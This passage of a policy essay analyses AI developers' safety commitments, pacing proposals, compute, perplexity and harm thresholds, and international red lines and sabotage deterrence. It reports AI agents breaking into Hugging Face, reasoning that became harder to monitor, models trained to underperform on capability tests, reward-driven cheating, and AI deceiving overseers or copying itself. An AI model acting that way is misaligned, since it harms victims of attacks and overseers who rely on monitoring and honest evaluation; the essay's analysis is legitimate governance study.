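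However, one safeguard had weakened. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra's system card reported that this reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. A company that counts monitoring towards the required protections has to check with each new model that the monitoring still works.

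OpenAI gave Astra a rating that could require a halt, which the simple cost example would not have predicted. This may be partly because a few weeks of work were enough to satisfy the rule, while a second incident after the Hugging Face one would have hurt the company far more. The rating also had commercial value. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and a model that finds flaws nobody else has found is attractive to defenders.

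All the decisions remained with OpenAI. It notified the US government, but a White House official told Axios that it had done so voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses these dangers. OpenAI denied this.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

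Anthropic had rewritten its own responses six months earlier. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought every leading developer should do. GovAI's comparison brings out the main changes:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | An implied pause in development and release | No promise to pause |
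| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of weights by state-level attackers | Stronger security required at a higher threshold | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that risks were acceptable | Work towards the company's published goals; a "strong argument" about risk recommended for the whole industry |
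| Public reporting | Mainly documents about single models | A risk report every three to six months as well |

The risk reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal model that the company thinks adds significant risk. They must also explain why the company decided to go ahead. If that decision rests partly on how little its models add to the danger from other developers' models, both the board and the outside trust must approve the report.

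Anthropic sets out its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them ambitious but achievable and says that missing them would reflect poorly on it, but they are not hard commitments. It also promised to make a serious effort to match a rival's protections if they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

A company can also lose a trigger by removing a risk from its policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions cyber operations, which the earlier policy had kept under assessment but not made a formal category. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Just over six months after version 3.0, OpenAI issued its first Critical rating, for a model's cyber capability.

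Karnofsky's case for the change starts with the security measures that the old policy would soon have required. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, which would have required the company to protect their weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" for anyone.

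He argues that an impossible target motivates people less than a difficult one, just as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. The jailbreak goal had been hard but within reach, so staff organised their work around it. At the next level, they could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not take effect soon.

He also thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone in present conditions, and the grey zone is only one of his reasons. He argues that some rivals close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity, and that a company leading the race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down than one that has fallen behind. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone could specify those circumstances in advance.

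### The dispute over the revision

The commenter under Karnofsky's essay regards the revision as a broken promise. The commenter writes that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said it was ready to pause if it could not stop state-backed hackers. The commenter had repeatedly warned that this level of security was unattainable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it.

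Karnofsky and the commenter agree that the old target was unachievable. They disagree about what Anthropic owed the people who had relied on it. Karnofsky accepts that the company gave a misleading impression, but wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser rule is worse. That is a fair way to judge a plan, but Anthropic owed more than a better plan to people who took a job there, or supported it over a competitor, partly because of the promise.

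GovAI worries that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a warning that few people could ignore, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release would cause less alarm. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without adopting the reports. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as setting a minimum number of staff to work on its safety goals or requiring board approval for releases above a certain capability level.

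GovAI still narrowly favours the change. It sees three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals; keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much its own models add to the risk; or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the third, partly because it had never expected Anthropic to pause.

That reasoning is sound if the promise was already empty. But a promise that a company will probably break can still make it prepare, and Karnofsky credits the old policy with much of the work on jailbreaks. He replies that staff worked hard because the goal was public and their leaders supported it, and that the threat of a pause added little. The roadmap keeps the public goal but removes the threat, so its results over the next few years should help show how much the threat mattered.

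Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. So far he has been right. The slowdowns of 2026 lasted weeks, and the clearest one followed an incident.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced two new restraints in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

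Neither measure is an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky proposed in 2024. The delay was a decision about one model and had no stated trigger. Amodei presented both measures as a demonstration of his principles. The wait's only condition is that a model is new. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, so the company cannot escape the wait by disputing a test.

A short wait before using a new model delays research only slightly, because researchers keep working with the previous one. Suppose each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the last. In a 14-day wait, they finish what would have taken about nine days with the new model, so they lose a little under five days per model. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 30 days.

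Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait through the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. These are forecasts of events that have not happened, but the comparison is plausible because the 14-day wait applies to every new model, so its effects add up, whereas the six-week delay happens only once.

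Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. A short delay may cost a company less than its managers fear, though the market's reaction to a six-week delay is a poor guide to what would follow a year-long pause.

Amodei's essay contains one true if-then commitment. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Stopping is about as strong as a response can be, but the trigger is a change of mind at the company, and he names no evidence that would cause it.

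### Giving governments the power to block

Amodei's proposals for legislation would take part of the decision away from companies. He had already called for governments to be able to block dangerous systems in June 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*. The November essay set out five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally.
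- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, would keep companies from using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The pace of development would depend on safety, so that models above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching safeguards.

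The government could stop a company from releasing a model commercially, training it or using it internally if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

The last principle is an if-then commitment with the force of law. It would remove the conflict of interest in the cost example, because the official who reads the evidence would not bear the cost of the pause. It would not solve the measurement problem. The waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so an agency would have to interpret "significantly", a word that has already caused problems in the weapons thresholds. A company could also try to avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant. Lifland estimates that the legal version would delay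 the automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait covers every improvement.

Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block models, but he expects contested judgments whenever they use it, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. However, he doubts that rules tied to capability thresholds are the best way to slow development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

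Liability law could reduce the conflict of interest without an official having to make a decision. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. In the invented example, if courts made the company bear $50 billion of the damage instead of $10 billion, a $6 billion pause would be worth it to the company at a 12 percent chance of damage instead of 60 percent. This effect is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

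The proposals may not become law soon. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) says they were poorly received outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects their chances to improve once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

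### Lines from 2020

Sceptics can also apply the if-then idea backwards. Suppose a worried researcher in 2020 had listed the events that should stop AI development until someone had dealt with the danger. The list might have included an AI system that troubleshoots virology experiments better than most virologists, one that writes most of its developer's code, and one that escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems. All of these have happened, and development has continued, with interruptions of a few weeks. Sceptics can argue that people should now honour the commitments they would have made in 2020, because they would have made them before so much money depended on crossing these thresholds.

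The argument's weakness is that its author already knows what happened and can choose the lines to fit. Actual past promises are better evidence. According to Fortune, OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, and in 2026 it released Astra, which has Critical capability. This comparison is also inexact, because the earlier limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

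Defenders of the companies can answer that early thresholds were guesses and that people have since learned where the danger is. That is a good answer for virology, because the models scored highly on written questions but did not help novices succeed in the 2026 laboratory trial. A halt triggered by those scores would probably have come too early.

The same defence does not work for the break-in at Hugging Face, because the event on the 2020 list was itself a harm. Nothing researchers have learned since makes it less serious than it would have seemed in 2020.

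## Thresholds on compute, test scores and harm

Regulators and companies can avoid some arguments over words such as "significantly" by basing thresholds on something other than capability. They have tried the amount of computing used in training, scores on named tests, a statistical measure called perplexity, and the size of the harm a model might cause. A good substitute must be exactly measurable and rise with the danger.

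### Counting operations

Before training a language model, a developer can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training will take. For most designs, the total is about six operations per weight for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union, the US government and California have each attached duties to a count of this kind:

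| Measure | Operations | What the developer must do above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety test results |
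| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework and follow it |

None of these thresholds bans a model. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers that model as capable as those above it.

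Many leading models may fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than that. California's law does not class a model below the threshold as a "frontier model", however capable it is, so its developer need not publish the report required for each new frontier model. Anthropic still has company-wide duties under the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold.

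A count of training operations becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, while Anthropic's example of a normal year assumed a threefold gain. The table tracks an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations to produce.

| Years later | Operations needed, with sixfold yearly gains | With threefold yearly gains |
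|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

A developer could produce the ability with fewer operations than even the European limit after about 15 months at the faster rate, or about 25 months at the slower rate. If a legislature took two years to pass a bill with that limit, the limit would already be outdated at the faster rate and would become outdated soon after passage at the slower rate.

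A fixed compute threshold also covers more harmless models each year, because computing gets cheaper. David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, made this complaint about a proposed federal limit of 10²⁵ operations. He said that leading models use roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and that the limit would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the argument, because raising the limit to 10²⁷ would spare small companies but also exempt most of the Claude models of 2026.

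The disclosure surprised people who estimate these figures from outside. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that some of them took less than 10²⁶. The developer can count operations exactly, but a regulator needs the developer's records to check the count. backslashN worries that agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres will fail if smaller, unmonitored centres can train dangerous models. Nesov replies that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models may well have used more, and that the agreements depend on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need.

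Compute is still a reasonable first filter, which is the only use Koessler and colleagues recommended for it. Both the EU and California can revise their definitions, and will have to do so often. A low limit does less damage if crossing it only triggers a short assessment, because most of the harmless models would then pass quickly.

### Scores on named tests

Some companies have used test scores as thresholds. Magic, a start-up that develops AI programmers, promised in its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024) to introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Anyone with the model could check whether it had passed this threshold. But programming is only a rough proxy for general ability, and a model could score above 50 percent without being much use to someone making a weapon. LiveCodeBench also keeps adding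 problems from recent contests, so that models can be tested on problems they didn't see in training. As a result, the same model can score differently depending on which months' problems the evaluators use.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set two limits in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Both limits concern how the finished product behaves, not what it could do without its safeguards. They are also a reminder that a precise limit can be lenient. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

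Even a threshold set as a simple fraction needs a rule for handling chance. If the test has 200 restricted questions and a model's true answer rate is 6 percent, it will still answer fewer than one in 20 about 23 percent of the time. A company that tests several versions and releases the one that passes is more likely to release a model whose true rate is above the threshold.

Progress on a test also slows near the top, so a threshold there may never be reached. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93 percent. Models that nobody now considers dangerous would have crossed a 60 percent threshold long ago, but a model might never reach 95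 percent without cheating.

Companies normally have a reason to inflate test scores, but a threshold on capability gives them a reason to keep scores down. They can do this by testing a model with poor prompts, or by training it to do badly on certain types of questions. If the threshold limits harmful answers instead, a company can train its model to refuse questions like those in the test but still answer them when they are worded differently. An evaluator can prevent much of this by keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly.

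An index of many tests stays useful longer than a single test. The notes page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the statistical method behind the index Anthropic uses. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability on a common scale. If a model passes almost every easy test and half the hard ones, the method places its ability near the difficulty of the hard tests. Evaluators can then replace a saturated test with a harder one and keep the same scale. However, the score depends on the choice of tests and models, as METR found when it estimated Anthropic's acceleration.

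### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss discussed earlier and is about 1.39 here.

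In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, for shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own results. OpenAI tests its models before the later stages of training, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

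Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. This is an if-then commitment with a numerical trigger. A limit on loss accounts for efficiency gains in pretraining better than a limit on compute, because better methods lower the loss just as more compute does.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, widened the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, suggesting shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The proposal lacks the details that would turn it into a commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people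 AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not suggest where to put the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Choosing the first limit would be urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that pace, OpenAI would reach a limit 0.05 below its current best loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old pace.

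### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but argued that loss has three weaknesses as a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
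|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can move the number by changing the model's training or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". If one token in a thousand contains the letter, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 10⁻²⁰, its average loss rises by about 0.046, which is more than the difference between o3 and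 GPT-4.5. The model would be nearly as useful as before.

The third objection is that if the limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Rewarding a model for results can teach it to cheat to get them.

Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the gains outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the whole text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for that. An outside evaluator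 could also test every company's models on the same secret text, but nobody has a similar correction for reinforcement learning.

It is also hard to know which loss is dangerous. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.70, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same fall would remove only a twelfth. Nobody had predicted that OpenAI's models would start solving open mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76.

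Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be one part of a better system. That seems right. Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These properties are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but they are much harder to measure, as the dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace showed.

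### Probability times severity

A limit on risk is defined in terms of harm. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths both come to ten expected deaths. Many people would still want a stricter limit on the first, because a very large disaster can do permanent damage to a society. Regulators can allow for this by setting a maximum probability for each level of severity.

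Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies use such a limit to set capability thresholds. In a hypothetical example, a company accepts an added chance of one in 1,000 per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. It expects five groups a year to attempt such an attack, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success without the model. To stay within the limit, the model can raise each group's chance by no more than 0.02 percentage points, so the company sets the threshold where the model multiplies that chance by 1.2. If it expected only one group, it could set the threshold at a factor of 2. The threshold therefore depends on the number of would-be attackers, which nobody knows.

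The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI avoids some of this difficulty because its risk tiers are defined by capabilities and probability estimates are optional. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers, so a company cannot list only thresholds its models have already passed. But each company still writes its own tiers, so models at the same tier in two companies' frameworks can pose different levels of danger.

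California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things listed in the bill, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

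In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same figures California uses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would have treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. The government would therefore look at models above the compute limit and could block only those that also exceeded the harm limit.

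Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's existing ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Amodei's proposals the following month went further, for example by including a waiting period.

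A threshold of 50 deaths is exact only when applied to deaths that have already happened. Before then, an official has to decide how probable the deaths must be. A model with a one-in-ten chance of contributing to 51 deaths clearly threatens them, but one with a one-in-ten-million chance arguably does not, and the figure of 50 doesn't determine where to draw the line between those cases. In California's definition, that depends on how the word "material" is read, much as a capability threshold depends on how "significantly" is read.

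Waiting for actual harm removes the uncertainty but delays the response. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in Senate Bill 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under that law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The break-in was a valuable warning partly because nobody was hurt, and a threshold based on injuries misses such warnings.

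### Estimating risk with a Bayesian network

A small example shows how the Bayesian networks proposed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* would produce an estimate of risk. The probability of each stage assumes that the attacker has completed the one before, and the numbers are invented:

| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets into a company's network | 10 percent | 30 percent |
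| Once inside, the attacker reaches the control systems unnoticed | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| Once there, the attacker does more than $1 billion of damage | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| All three | 0.05 percent | 0.6 percent |

With five attempts a year, the chance of at least one such disaster rises from about 0.25 percent to about 3 percent. A real network has more branches because one cause can affect several stages. For example, a good security team makes it harder both to get in and to go unnoticed.

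Analysts can then update these figures with new evidence. They might give their 20 percent estimate for the second stage the same weight as ten past attempts, two of them successful. If they then run 20 realistic exercises and the attacker goes unnoticed in only one, the combined record is three successes in 30. The estimate for that stage falls to 10 percent, and the chance of all three stages succeeding halves to 0.3 percent.

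The yearly figure, though, depends on four uncertain inputs (the number of attempts and the three probabilities), and their errors multiply. If each input could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about nine, compared with the factor of two that seismologists faced when they argued over the 150-kiloton limit. The estimate of 3 percent could then mean anything from 0.3 to 27 percent, a range too wide to show whether a model meets a limit of 1 percent. If all four errors ran in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81.

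The comparison between the two columns is more reliable. The model makes each attempt 12 times as likely to end in disaster, and that ratio does not depend on the number of attempts or on the last stage, because both are the same with and without the model. A company can therefore trust such a network more for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Rules and standards

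Lawyers have long compared exact limits with general ones. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow contrasts a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour, which is a rule, with a ban on driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule forbids, while a standard leaves someone to decide afterwards whether the conduct was acceptable. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, and drivers know in advance what is allowed. But it punishes a safe driver doing 60 on an empty road and permits a reckless one doing 50 in fog. A standard can treat both drivers correctly if the judge is competent and fair.

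Kaplow argues that rules work better when the same situation comes up often, because the work of writing them is spread over many cases. This supports using different methods at different stages of AI regulation. Developers release a great many models, most of them plainly harmless, and regulators can sort them by operation count at almost no cost. If 20 of 1,000 models are picked out for a full assessment, at $2 million each, regulators spend $40 million instead of $2 billion. Those 20 models differ from one another and from last year's, so a rule written for one may never apply again. Assessing them requires a standard, such as whether the risk is acceptable, and someone to apply it.

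*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles and close supervision, then make the requirements more specific as they learn which practices work. Making them specific is harder in AI than in most industries because the technology changes so quickly. Speed limits have stayed useful for decades because roads and human reactions change slowly, but Kaplan's figures suggest that California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations was out of date for many models about a year after the state adopted it.

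California's law mixes the two methods. A developer's compute and revenue determine whether the law applies, but the developer writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage the risks because they have most of the expertise, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. This suits a period in which nobody knows the right rules, but it depends on government bodies using that power.

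*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Two recently signed state laws provide for independent organisations to assess AI systems and for a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The independence standards will matter a great deal if companies choose and pay their own assessors, because an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to find the risk acceptable.

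## Red lines and deterrence between states

California can set rules for AI companies, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. If each government fears what the other's AI might do, the two can agree on limits, or one can threaten to act if the other crosses a line. Either way, the line serves to warn an adversary, which a company policy does not. Both sides must also know about the line beforehand, be able to see when it is crossed, find it hard to get around and expect a response, as they did with the Berlin garrison.

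### Two lists of red lines

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

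- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

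The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. A country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines.

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They urge governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The organisers offer ten examples but leave the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

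Governments have mostly responded in general terms. AI Safety in China reports that China's premier, Li Qiang, called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024. Segerie, one of the campaign's organisers, counted almost all members of the UN Security Council as favouring either regulation or red lines. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails at their 2026 summit. The most specific commitment is narrower and dates from 2024, when the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

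### Who could see a crossing

The organisers divide their examples into forbidden uses, which limit people, and forbidden behaviours, which they define as "what the AI systems can do." That definition mixes behaviour with ability. Someone may witness what a system does, but a system can have a dangerous ability for months without anything happening that an outsider would notice. The table therefore separates behaviours from abilities.

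| Kind of line | Example | Who could see someone cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | The country's own military |
| Use | Mass surveillance or social scoring | The people living under it, and journalists |
| Use | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | An enemy might recover the weapon, but could not easily tell whether a person had approved the attack |
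| Behaviour | A system copies itself without approval | Its developer, or the owner of the computer it reaches |
| Behaviour | A system unduly increases its power | Nobody, until someone defines "unduly" |
| Capability | A system could carry out a damaging cyberattack | Evaluators with access to the model |
| Capability | A system could help people design a weapon of mass destruction | Evaluators, after long and expensive trials |
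| Capability | A system could consistently mislead its overseers | Perhaps nobody, because successful deception would hide the ability |

The OECD's *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by outside contributors, explains that copying makes a better red line than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions and results. Power-seeking, by contrast, might include giving a persuasive answer or getting more computing power to finish a harmless task. The essay suggests describing one case that is definitely acceptable and another that definitely isn't, then studying examples to narrow the range between them. This would help with wording a line, but the contributors concede that developers of current language models probably can't prove that their systems won't cross it.

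The Beijing line on cyberattacks forbids the ability to carry them out, so Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026, very probably crosses it without its safeguards. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. The victims could see that attack, but whether it violated the Beijing wording depends on how large a loss counts as "serious". Governments had not agreed on how they would respond in either case.

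The nuclear agreement is fairly clear, but neither country can inspect the software in the other's command bunkers. Both may have accepted it because each already wanted to keep its own weapons under human control. A red line that every country would observe anyway needs little verification, but it also does little to change how countries behave.

### Threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, relies on fear instead of agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. The argument runs like this:

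1. A government learns that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.
2. It decides that it is in danger whatever happens next. If the rival controls the system, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control, everyone is at risk.
3. It threatens to sabotage the project, and makes small attacks if the rival carries on.
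4. The rival expects to lose its investment, so it abandons the bid or switches to less alarming methods.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the attacks might escalate, from hacking and corrupting a model in training to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips.

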